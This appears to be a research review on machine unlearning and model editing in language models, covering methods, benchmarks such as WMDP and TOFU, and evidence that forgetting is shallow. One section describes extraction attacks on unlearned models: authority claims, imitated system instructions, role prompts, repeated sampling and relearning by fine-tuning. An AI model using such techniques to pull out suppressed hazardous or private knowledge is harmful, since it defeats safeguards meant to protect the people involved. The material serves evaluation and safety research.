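# Shallow unlearning in language models: what it means for targeted forgetting and model editing

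## What unlearning and model editing are supposed to do

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge, skill or behaviour. Model editing, a related technique, changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one particular fact. Researchers have applied both to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and many have found the results shallow. The model gives the supposedly forgotten answer when someone asks in a new way or trains it a little more.

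A language model is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *weights*, usually billions of numbers, determine how it computes those probabilities from the input. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower a *loss*, which measures how low a probability the model gave the actual next token. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, between prompt and output. Unlike the weights, they vary from prompt to prompt. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually on much less text, and most unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual loss. A model has no index from facts to weights, so nobody can delete a fact from it as they would delete a row from a database.

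People want models to forget for four main reasons. Training text contains private data, and privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR give people a right to demand erasure. It also contains copyrighted books and articles, which models can sometimes recite, and hazardous knowledge, for example about reconstructing viruses. Finally, models pick up unwanted behaviour, such as writing hate speech. The targets vary widely in size. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between forgetting the answer to one question about a person, forgetting everything about that person, and forgetting a kind of behaviour. Hazardous knowledge can span a whole field, and nobody can list every training document that contains it.

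### Three different goals

Two sets of data define an unlearning task. The *forget set* is the data whose influence the method should remove, and the *retain set* is the data on which performance must stay the same. The definition of removal varies from paper to paper.

One goal is to make the model behave like a *retrained control*, a model trained from the start without the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) define unlearning this way in *Negative Preference Optimization*. Retraining removes the forget set's influence perfectly, but for a large model it is far too expensive to repeat for every request, even if some schemes retrain only parts of the model. In experiments, researchers avoid this expense by fine-tuning an existing model on data that includes the forget set, then fine-tuning a second copy without it to serve as the control.

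A different goal is *removal*, which means that the weights no longer hold the information in any recoverable form. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, an essay by a co-author of the researcher Aghyad Deeb, calls this stronger than the usual notion of unlearning and describes a test for it. The test is to fine-tune the model on some of a set of independent facts that should all be gone, and see whether its accuracy rises on the rest. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, give the safety argument for removal, which is that users can trick a model out of its refusals but can't get it to reveal knowledge it lacks.

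The weakest goal is *suppression*, in which the model stops giving the information but its weights still hold it. An example is training a chatbot to refuse certain questions.

Removing information from a model is different from making the model match the control. If other documents in the retain set carry the same fact, the control contains that fact too, and so does any model that matches it. A model could also lose a passage entirely but then assign it a far lower probability than a model never trained on it would. Anyone who measured this could infer that the passage was once in the training data. A patient who wants a diagnostic model to forget their medical record may want to prevent exactly that inference.

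Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) give a small example of suppression without removal in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They began with a model that had learned the biographies of 200 invented authors. One question asked for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They made the model unlearn ten of the authors until it no longer gave their names in answer to such questions, which met the goal of suppression. They then fine-tuned it on questions of the same form about other authors, such as Hsiao Yun-Hwa, born in Taipei. After a small number of updates, the model again produced names of forgotten authors. These names appeared nowhere in the new training data, so they can only have come from the weights, which means removal had failed. The model also didn't match a retrained control, which would have had no such names to recover.

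### The main methods and their objectives

Below, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The original model is $\pi_0$, the forget set is $D_F$, and the retain set is $D_R$. Each method adjusts $\theta$ to minimize its loss.

Gradient ascent (GA) runs training backwards. Ordinary training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and GA minimises the opposite on the forget set:

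$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Gradient ascent is meant to roughly undo the descent that taught the model the material. But it works by lowering the log-probability of that material, which can fall without limit. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that the gradient stays about the same size even after an answer has become very improbable, so later steps change the model about as much as earlier ones. In their experiments, general performance soon dropped to zero and the output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

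Gradient difference (GD) adds an anchor, in the form of ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = L_{\text{GA}} - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_R}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Maini and colleagues found that methods with access to the retain set did better than methods without it. However, the gradient ascent (GA) term still has no lower bound.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the proposal of Zhang and colleagues, repairs that term. It starts from direct preference optimisation, a way of training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and drops the preferred answer:

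$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The added 1 keeps the loss from falling below zero. If $r$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_0$, the NPO gradient is each example's GA gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r=1$ and this weight is 1, exactly as in GA. If training makes each token of a twenty-token answer ten times less probable, then $r=10^{-20}$, and with $\beta=0.1$ the weight falls to about 0.02, so the answer has little effect on further updates. For logistic regression, the same researchers proved that the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under GA but only logarithmically under NPO. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO reduces to GA.

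GA, GD and NPO all work on output probabilities. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues introduced, works on activations. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the activations at one chosen layer for token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ the same activations in a frozen copy of the original model. Then, averaging over the tokens $t$ of texts in each set,

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{t\in D_F}\,\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in D_R}\,\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2$$

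Here $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far to push along it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on preserving everything else. Training moves the activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers have trouble processing, while leaving those on harmless text where they were. Li and colleagues update only the chosen layer and the two before it. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the choice of layers as a setting to tune, which controls how local the change is.

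Training on random labels is a method for skills more than for facts. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, applied it to tasks with two possible answers, a right one $y$ and a wrong one $y'$. In every pass through the data they picked one of the two at random and trained the model on it. On average, this amounts to minimising

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,y')\in D_F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]$$

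which is smallest when the model finds both answers equally likely. Accuracy should then be 50%, the same as guessing, and the researchers call whatever remains above 50% the forget gap.

Four of these losses depend on the probabilities of particular answers, and RMU's depends on activations over particular texts. None has a term for what the weights store. An optimiser can lower any of them either by removing the knowledge or by preventing the model from using it to answer, so a low loss on the forget set is evidence only of suppression.

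Locate-and-edit methods start instead from a hypothesis about where a model stores a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave a model prompts about facts, such as the Space Needle's city, and scrambled the subject's name. They then restored single activations to their original values and recorded which ones brought back the right answer. At the last token of the name, the middle layers mattered, especially their feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one weight matrix $W$ in such a block as a store of key–value pairs. It maps a key $k$, a vector that represents the subject, to a value $v=Wk$, a vector that carries facts about the subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes the key $k_*$ by averaging over short texts that end in the subject's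 name, searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaces $W$ with $\hat W = W+\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and $\Lambda$ is the gap $v_*-Wk_*$, scaled so that $\hat W k_*=v_*$ exactly. Of all the changes that achieve this, the formula gives the one that disturbs other stored pairs least. As Das and Roy (2026) note in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, MEMIT, a successor from 2023, extends the approach to larger collections of facts. It inserts many pairs at once and divides the change among several middle layers.

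### What the benchmarks measure

Three benchmarks recur throughout the literature, and success means something different in each.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, is a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668. Experts wrote questions that lie close to dangerous knowledge without stating it, so that the set would be safe to publish. The unlearning method is given papers and documents on the subject but not the questions. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on the questions falls to about 25%, the level of guessing, while its scores hold up on general tests, chiefly MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Li and colleagues found that RMU lowered the accuracy of the open model Zephyr-7B from 63.7% to 31.2% on biosecurity and from 44.0% to 28.2%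 on cybersecurity, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The losses were large, however, in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects nearest the target.

WMDP has no retrained control, and accuracy near 25% alone shows only suppression. (Accuracy far below 25% would be a bad sign, since a model must know the right answers to avoid them so reliably.) Li and colleagues therefore trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that try to read the answer from a model's activations. The probes did little better than chance, and the researchers concluded that RMU does not merely mask the knowledge. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* qualifies that conclusion by showing that deleting a single direction from an RMU model's activations restores much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge. This suggests that RMU mainly adds noise to the activations but also makes some deeper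 change.

The benchmark is still in regular use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) keeps the original setup, with subject documents as the forget set, Wikipedia text as the retain set and RMU as the method to beat. Some work now counts partial suppression as success, even when scores stay well above chance. Das and Roy compared GA, GD, a representation-based method and their own method on three newer models, and no method took any model below 37% in any of the three subjects. GA reduced Qwen3-8B's average score from 62.1% to 39.8% and lowered its general performance by about an eighth.

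TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, gets its control by inventing the facts. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors who do not exist. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the control is a copy that only ever saw the others. Since answers are free text there is no chance score, and the control's behaviour serves as the reference. For each question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio. If an answer $a$ has $n$ tokens and the model gives it the probability $p$, let its score be $s(a)=p^{1/n}$, which corrects for length. The ratio is then

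$$R=\frac{\text{average score of the wrong answers}}{s(a^*)}$$

where $a^*$ is a paraphrase of the right answer. If the question is which genre the invented Carmen Montenegro writes in, the ratio sets wrong answers such as "romance" against "historical fiction". A low value means that the model still leans towards the truth, even if it no longer says so. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution, then compares the unlearned model's ratios on the forget set with the control's. A p-value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting.

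By that standard, GA, GD and the other baselines in the original paper failed even at forgetting two authors, and when the forget set was larger, the models that scored well were no longer usable. Zhang and colleagues later passed the threshold for 20 authors using NPO plus a retain term, with little loss of general performance. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models. But its pass mark is lenient, because a p-value above 0.05 means only that one test on one statistic failed to detect a difference, and one may still exist. Maini and colleagues themselves warn that a method might change a model's output only for a particular query and others close to it.

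*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, namely BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. It has six criteria. Three serve the person who asks for deletion. The model should not recite the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three serve the company that runs the model. Performance elsewhere should survive unlearning, even when requests are large or keep coming. The scores for recitation and answers measure overlap with the true wording on a scale from 0 to 100, and here too the reference is the control. The control does not score zero, because a model that never saw an article can still guess some of its words. On the news articles, it scored 20.8 for recitation and 33.1 for answers, against 58.4 and 63.9 for the model before unlearning.

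Without a retain term, GA and NPO both drove the recitation and answer scores to exactly 0. This suppressed the articles completely, but the results were nothing like the control's. The models had collapsed, and their score on the retain set also fell from 55.2 to 0. With a retain term, NPO stopped the model from reciting the articles, but the model could still tell people what was in them. Its recitation score was 1.2, far below the control's, and its answer score was 54.6, far above the control's.

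The privacy criterion uses a membership inference attack, which predicts whether a text was in a model's training data from the model's loss on that text. Lee and colleagues measure how well the attack separates forget-set texts from unseen texts with AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, and report $(\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{control}})/\text{AUC}_{\text{control}}$. A method succeeds if this value is between −5% and 5%. NPO with a retain term scored 105.8% because it made the forget-set articles so improbable that the attack could distinguish them from unseen texts.

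### Narrow forgetting and reversible forgetting

Unlearning can be shallow in two ways. Forgetting is *narrow* when it holds on the trained examples but not on new questions, formats or tasks, as with the model that no longer recited the news but still answered questions about it. Forgetting is *reversible* when it holds only until someone trains the model further. Such training, called *relearning*, restores the material with less training than teaching it afresh would take. This comparison matters because any capable model can learn a fact from a text that states it. A fair test therefore sets a *recovery budget*, which is the amount of data, computing or training steps allowed. It also either keeps the forgotten facts out of the relearning data, as Yoon and colleagues did, or gives the retrained control the same further training and compares the two models.

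Either failure can occur without the other. After random-label training on an easy set of science questions, the model that Zhang, Choshen and Andreas studied still got 86% of new questions from the same set right, so the forgetting was narrow. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on new questions fell to 50%, which was as broad as the test could show forgetting to be, yet linear probes could still recover the right answers from the activations about as well as before. A probe is not a relearning test, but this result does show that there was something left to bring back. Conceivably, a model could also do the opposite and keep its wrong answer for one wording through a great deal of further training while answering every other wording correctly.

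The two failures also differ in who can exploit them. Anyone who can ask the model a question can get past narrow forgetting, but relearning requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service offered by the model's owner.

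## Whether forgetting carries over to new questions and tasks

An unlearning method trains on a finite list of examples, but the goal is usually to make the model forget something broader, such as a skill or everything about a person. Researchers test whether the forgetting extends that far by asking questions that were not on the list. They test a skill with new examples of the same task, and a fact by rewording the question, changing its format or translating it.

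### Skills and random labels

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas ran the broadest experiment on skills, trying random-label training on standard language tasks. They count 21 tasks but name only 19. The tasks cover commonsense reasoning, school science, reading comprehension, mathematics, toxic language and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). When a task offered more than two answers, they kept the right one and one wrong one, so that guessing always scores 50%.

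For each task, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, on up to 1,000 examples with correct answers. This nearly always raised its accuracy on new questions. They then trained it on the same examples with random answers for up to 100 passes, keeping the learning rate low because a model will forget anything if the rate is high enough. Finally, they tested it on questions that appeared in neither phase.

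Besides the forget gap, they report a forget ratio, which takes account of how well the model did before forgetting. If $A_{\text{tuned}}$ is the accuracy after the correct labels and $A_{\text{forget}}$ the accuracy after the random ones,

$$\text{forget gap}=A_{\text{forget}}-\tfrac{1}{2},\qquad \text{forget ratio}=\frac{A_{\text{tuned}}-A_{\text{forget}}}{A_{\text{tuned}}-\tfrac{1}{2}}$$

If a model scores 55% after forgetting, its gap from chance (50%) is 5 points, whatever it scored before. If the fine-tuned model scored 95%, it has lost 40 of the 45 points it had above chance, and the ratio is 0.89. If it scored 56%, it has lost one point of six, and the ratio is 0.17. When the fine-tuned score is this close to 50%, a point of noise can change the ratio a great deal, so the ratio should be reported with the gap.

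The table gives accuracy on new questions for ten of the tasks, after random-label training on 100 and on 1,000 examples.

| Task | What the model must decide | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Forget gap at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | Easier school science questions | 84% | 86% | 36 points |
| SciQ | Science questions | 84% | 76% | 26 |
| CREAK | Whether a commonsense claim is true | 71% | 77% | 27 |
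| PIQA | Which way of doing a physical task works | 71% | 69% | 19 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science questions | 66% | 50% | 0 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 77% | 50% | 0 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 71% | 50% | 0 |
| RTE | Entailment | 57% | 50% | 0 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment | 61% | 79% | 29 |
| WNLI | Entailment that turns on a pronoun | 97% | 97% | 47 |

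With 1,000 examples, accuracy fell to 50% on eight of the 19 tasks. These were mostly tests of language, such as entailment and grammaticality, while accuracy on most of the commonsense and science tasks stayed well above chance. However, accuracy also fell to 50% on the harder science questions, and it hardly dropped on two of the entailment tasks. On some of the resistant tasks, accuracy stayed higher than it was before any fine-tuning. There, training on correct labels had improved the model's answers to new questions, and training on random labels for the same examples didn't fully undo the improvement.

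The stopping rule makes the successes look better than they were. Each run ended as soon as test accuracy dropped below 50%, so a run fluctuating around 55% could end on a single unusually low measurement. The rule can't explain the failures, because accuracy in those runs never fell to chance.

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas trained a model to forget one task and tested it on another, for every pair of tasks. The amount of forgetting depended mainly on the task tested, and much less on the task the model was trained to forget. Entailment and similar tasks were generally easy to disrupt whichever task was used for training, and commonsense tasks were generally hard to disrupt. Many tasks lost more accuracy after training on random labels for some other task than after training on random labels for the task itself. For example, after random-label training on science questions, the model still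 answered other science questions correctly but began to guess on entailment.

Unlearning can leave the target skill intact while damaging a skill that nobody meant to change, which is worse than only failing to remove the target. A test on the training examples would reveal neither problem, and standard benchmarks may also miss the damage. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) generated harmless questions to find gaps that these benchmarks miss. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 98.7% of test questions that the original model could answer. Because the search targeted failures, this figure does not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, but it shows that a good general score can hide severe damage in specific areas.

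### Predictors and checks

A skill's difficulty doesn't predict whether it will resist forgetting, since the model forgot the harder science questions and kept the easier ones. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas found two weak predictors. One is the model's confidence, measured as the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one before the random-label phase. Tasks with lower confidence were easier to forget, but the evidence is shaky because the researchers call confidence a weak predictor in their abstract and say in their conclusion that it isn't predictive. The other is the variance of the model's activations at the last token of the question, summed over all dimensions. Forgetting spread more readily to new questions when a task's questions produced similar activations, which fits the idea that narrow tasks are easier to forget than broad ones. Neither measure predicted which individual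 questions within a task the model would forget. The only pattern they found at that level was that the examples a model learned first tended to be the last it forgot.

They also tested whether the pattern depended on their choice of method and model. The same tasks resisted forgetting when the researchers trained on flipped labels, where the answer is always wrong, and when they repeated the experiment on GPT-J, a somewhat weaker model with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-2, with 124 million. Their check on the amount of data is less convincing. They describe forgetting with 100 examples as similar to forgetting with 1,000, but none of the 19 tasks reached 50% with 100 examples, and BoolQ differed by 27 points between the two runs. More data helped on many tasks, but it didn't help on the easier science questions and made the result worse on MultiNLI.

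GPT-J, the second-newest of these models, dates from 2021, and there appears to be no replication on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the same tasks would be easy or hard for newer models. There is more evidence for the general warning that forgetting on the training examples is a poor guide to forgetting on new ones, because studies of facts also support it.

### The same fact in another format

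Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, made models unlearn what they knew about 200 famous people and then asked for the same kinds of facts in four formats. For Stephen King, the model might have to answer a direct question, fill in a blank, choose from a list, or spell the answer out character by character. In each case they measured the probability of the correct answer. On Llama 3 8B it fell by the following proportions:

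| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Training to refuse | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| Preference training towards refusal | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |

The two refusal methods train on question-and-answer pairs, and their effect weakens as the format becomes less like those pairs. After refusal training, the model still gave the correct option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 67%, down from 71%. It had also begun to refuse direct questions about *other* people, and the probability of correct answers to those questions fell by almost half. This suggests that it had learned to refuse a type of question more than to forget a person.

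Gradient ascent and NPO train on running text, so they do about equally well on direct questions and fill-in-the-blank questions. Their weakness comes from their losses, which lower the probability of particular tokens. Training that makes "1947" unlikely after "Stephen King was born in" does not directly lower the probability of the letter A, even when A is the label of the option "1947". Nor does it directly affect the digits or letters of a spelled-out answer, since these are different tokens from the whole word. On a second model, Mistral 7B, NPO cut spelled-out answers by 80%, but it also cut them by 72% for people in the retain set, so most of the reduction was general damage.

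Ye and colleagues propose changing how the model represents the person, regardless of the question asked. Their method edits one weight matrix, much as ROME does, so that the model treats "Stephen King" as, for example, "Donald Trump" and retrieves facts about Trump instead. On Llama 3 8B, it beat the other methods in all four formats and did little harm to performance on the retain set. However, the model still assigned a 54% probability to the correct option in multiple-choice questions.

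Multiple choice was also the harder test of forgetting in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026), which erased 18 real topics, from Harry Potter to the Second World War. Each test question had an open version and a version with four options. After RMU, the small model Gemma 2 2B answered only 7% of the open questions correctly but 43% of the multiple-choice ones, where guessing would give 25%. A model may fail to produce an answer and still recognise it. Forgetting doesn't explain all of the low open score, however, because the same model correctly answered only 46% of open questions on neighbouring topics. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU brought multiple-choice accuracy down to 23%, close to guessing, so this test showed no remaining knowledge of the erased topics.

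The question format can thus determine whether an unlearning method seems to work, and the formats do not always rank in the same order by how much forgetting they show. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning and far fewer on differently phrased questions about the same claims. True-or-false questions showed the most forgetting there, while multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions showed the least.

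Tests that only reword the questions give less clear evidence of narrow forgetting than their reputation suggests, because they can reveal it only if the model has forgotten the training examples in the first place. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested 13 methods on reworded TOFU questions and concluded that existing methods mostly erase exact expressions and leave paraphrases intact. Their scores for ten forgotten authors on Llama 2 7B don't quite fit that conclusion. After NPO, the average per-token probability of the right answer was 61% on the reworded questions, against 12% for a retrained control, which is certainly a failure to forget. But it was 84% on the original questions. The model had barely forgotten those either, probably because the researchers tuned every method to preserve general performance.

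At least one method seems to work well across question types. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), Ministral 3 3B showed knowledge of 88% of the forget set before unlearning, counting all question types together. After NPO the rate was 62%, although one group of question types alone detected only 30%. After JensUn++ it was 0% on every group, with almost no loss on the retain set or MMLU. Narrow forgetting is therefore common with current methods but perhaps avoidable, though a rate of 0% across many question types is still only evidence of suppression.

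### Prompts designed to get an answer

Someone who wants the forgotten information can do more than rephrase questions. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) measured how much more information they can recover this way in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, also described the study in a Microsoft Research blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

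One experiment tested six unlearning methods on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that had been trained on all the TOFU authors. Four of the methods change the weights: NPO, RMU, a simplified NPO called SimNPO, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible false answers. The other two leave the weights unchanged and add either worked examples with wrong answers or a set of learned vectors to the prompt. With two authors to forget, all six methods passed TOFU's statistical test. The p-values were between 0.77 and 0.999 for the weight-changing methods, and 0.27 and 0.41 for the prompt-based ones. With 20 authors to forget, the prompt-based methods failed, with p-values of 0.006 or less.

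Gupta and colleagues attacked only the four methods that change weights. For each of the 40 questions about the two authors, a second language model wrote prompts in eight styles. Some assigned the model a role, some claimed authority or imitated system instructions, and others reworded the question or gave the model a text to complete. If a prompt failed, the second model revised it and tried again. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, compared each response with the reference answer and gave it a leakage score from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.2 counted as leaks.

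By this measure, the unlearned models leaked nearly as much as the original. The average leak rates were 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for AltPO and 84.3% for RMU, against 87.5% with no unlearning. Prompts that claimed authority or imitated system instructions drew out the most, with leak rates from 82.5% to 90%. Multiple-choice prompts drew out the least, at 45% to 70%, the opposite of what Suslik and colleagues found. The scoring may explain this, since it compares answers with a full reference sentence, and a short choice from a list has little in common with one. The questions that leaked also differed between methods. For instance, the leakage scores of NPO and AltPO were almost uncorrelated, so the failures don't come from a few facts that are hard for every method to remove.

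The comparison with 87.5% doesn't show how much the strategic prompting added. The plainest prompts, which did little more than ask the question and request a factual answer, already had leak rates of 77.5% to 82.5%, and Gupta and colleagues give no rate for the bare English question under the same judge. The gap may come mostly from a difference in what is measured, since TOFU's test compares the probabilities of prepared answers and the judge evaluates what the model writes.

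The other complication is the lack of a retrained control. The judge sometimes counted a wrong answer as a leak. TOFU lists the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti as a florist and a game developer. The SimNPO model said they were an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored this answer 0.739. When one of the researchers rated ten responses without seeing the scores, the ratings agreed with the judge's on seven. Across all 1,280 responses, the judge's scores correlated strongly (0.92) with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. But a wrong answer in the right sentence pattern also has a high overlap. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a control that had never seen the forgotten authors still scored 37% on a version of this measure. Some of the 73% to 84% must therefore come from similar guesses, but the share can't be determined without a control.

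It can't all be guesswork, though. The AltPO model wrote that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. A model would be unlikely to guess that, so the fact must have survived in the weights. The paper's main example, in which the SimNPO model placed his birth in Kuwait City, is weak because a reader might guess that from his name.

Asking the same question repeatedly may be enough to recover forgotten information, even without clever prompts. Most evaluations record only the model's single most probable response, whereas chatbots usually pick each token at random in proportion to its probability. *Leak@k* reports that almost all existing methods let forgotten information resurface when $k$ responses to the same question are sampled. If the responses are independent and each has a probability $p$ of containing the fact, the chance of at least one leak is $1-(1-p)^k$.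 With a 5% leak rate per response, that chance reaches 64% after twenty tries.

### Other languages

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without any tricks. Only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

The test behind this seemingly reassuring result may have been unable to detect much leakage. The model had learned about the authors in English, and there are no scores for how well it answered in the other languages before unlearning. If it couldn't say in Japanese who won the Prix Goncourt even then, its failure to do so afterwards is not evidence of forgetting. The measure may also have missed leaks, because a response counted as one only if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference answer was above 0.3. The researchers describe translating the questions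 but not the reference answers. If those answers stayed in English, a correct answer in Arabic script would have scored close to zero.

Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, avoided both problems and came to a different conclusion. They translated TOFU into ten languages and trained the multilingual model Aya Expanse 8B on all ten versions. Then they made the model forget two authors in one language and compared the probability of the right answers before and after in every language. They used probability instead of ROUGE because ROUGE works badly for languages such as Arabic and Farsi, where words take many forms.

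Forgetting was mostly limited to the language used for unlearning. After unlearning in English, the model credited Al-Kuwaiti with an invented "Pearl of the Persia award" when asked in English, but still with the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. The three methods tested (two kinds of gradient difference and NPO) produced very similar patterns. Some forgetting spread to other languages, but unevenly. With one method, unlearning in English cut the probability of the right answers in Russian to 38% of its earlier value, while unlearning in Russian cut the probability in English to 20%. Languages with similar syntax affected each other more, but the correlation was modest (0.35 to 0.40).

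The two studies contradict each other less than their headline results suggest. Farashah and colleagues taught the model every fact in each of ten languages, so it may have stored partly separate copies that unlearning could remove one at a time. Gupta and colleagues taught each fact only in English. Real training data probably falls between these cases, with famous facts appearing in many languages and obscure ones in only one. If the training data covers the facts to be deleted in several languages, testing only in English is clearly not enough.

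Unlearning stereotypes gave different results from unlearning facts. Farashah and colleagues trained the same model, in English, to answer "Unknown" to questions that prompted it to link a trait to a nationality. The share of stereotyped answers then fell in all ten languages. They attribute this to representations that the languages share. Another possible reason is that the model was learning a response here, whereas in the other experiment it was losing particular facts. The experiments differ in target, training and question format, so they don't show which of these caused the different results.

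### Content derived from the forget set

The broadest tests measure whether forgetting extends to material that builds on the forget set without repeating it. How far it should extend depends on the goal. Someone who wants to match a model retrained without the forget set must preserve whatever the model could have learned elsewhere, but a publisher might expect a model that has forgotten a novel to know nothing about its plot, even from other sources.

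In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three forget sets: a fantasy novel, toxic comments and biological-weapons material. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on the forget set and looked for fluent sentences that became more probable as a result, which suggests that those sentences carry something the forget set teaches. They kept the sentences whose activations were far from those of the forget set. Then they unlearned the forget set with NPO or RMU and applied seven standard measures to both the forget set and the derived sentences. In 61.1% of cases the average scores for the two differed by more than half a standard deviation, and in most of these the derived sentences scored as less forgotten.

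That is good evidence that a score on the forget set doesn't show whether a model has forgotten related text. However, it is a stress test, because Jia and colleagues chose sentences on which they expected the measures to disagree. Their motivating experiment with fan fiction is weaker evidence. After unlearning a novel, a model still showed familiarity with fan fiction based on it, especially with sentences unlike those in the book. But the researchers had also fine-tuned the model on that fan fiction and hadn't tried to remove it, so a perfect retrained control would have shown the same familiarity.

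Forgetting should also carry over to questions that need one further step of reasoning. If a model has forgotten who Prince Charles's son is, it shouldn't be able to give the son's birthday. Wang and colleagues found that existing unlearning methods did badly on such questions, and model editing has the same problem.

### Limits of these designs

The models named above are small by current standards, with 124 million to about 8 billion parameters. A larger model can usually reach a fact in more ways, through related facts or reasoning, which would make narrow forgetting more likely. But it might also have a more unified representation of a topic, which would make narrow forgetting less likely. None of these experiments compares enough model sizes to show which effect is stronger.

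Much of the evidence on facts comes from TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors that a model learns about only through brief fine-tuning on nearly fixed wording. The facts in a privacy or safety case come from pretraining, often from many documents that word them differently. Ye et al. and Suslik et al. used real people and topics, and found that format mattered there too. But nobody has a control model retrained without those real facts, so it is hard to tell what a model still remembers from what it could infer.

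Finally, most of these tests measure only a model's outputs. If a model gives a correct answer that it could hardly have guessed, the information is still in its weights. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that the information is gone, because another prompt, language or sample might have produced the right answer, and the activations may still encode it, as Zhang, Choshen and Andreas showed with linear probes.

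## What can still be read inside a model after unlearning

Two models can give the same output to every prompt and still contain different information, so outputs alone can't show whether unlearning removed the targeted knowledge. Researchers therefore also examine the activations, and sometimes change them to see whether the missing answers return.

### Why outputs cannot prove forgetting

The simplest example is an image classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes. It has ten output units, one per class, and predicts the class whose unit has the highest value. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, point out that anyone can make such a network "forget" a class by deleting its output unit. Deleting the aeroplane unit reduces accuracy on aeroplanes to zero, but every earlier layer still computes what it did before, including the features the network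 used to recognise aeroplanes.

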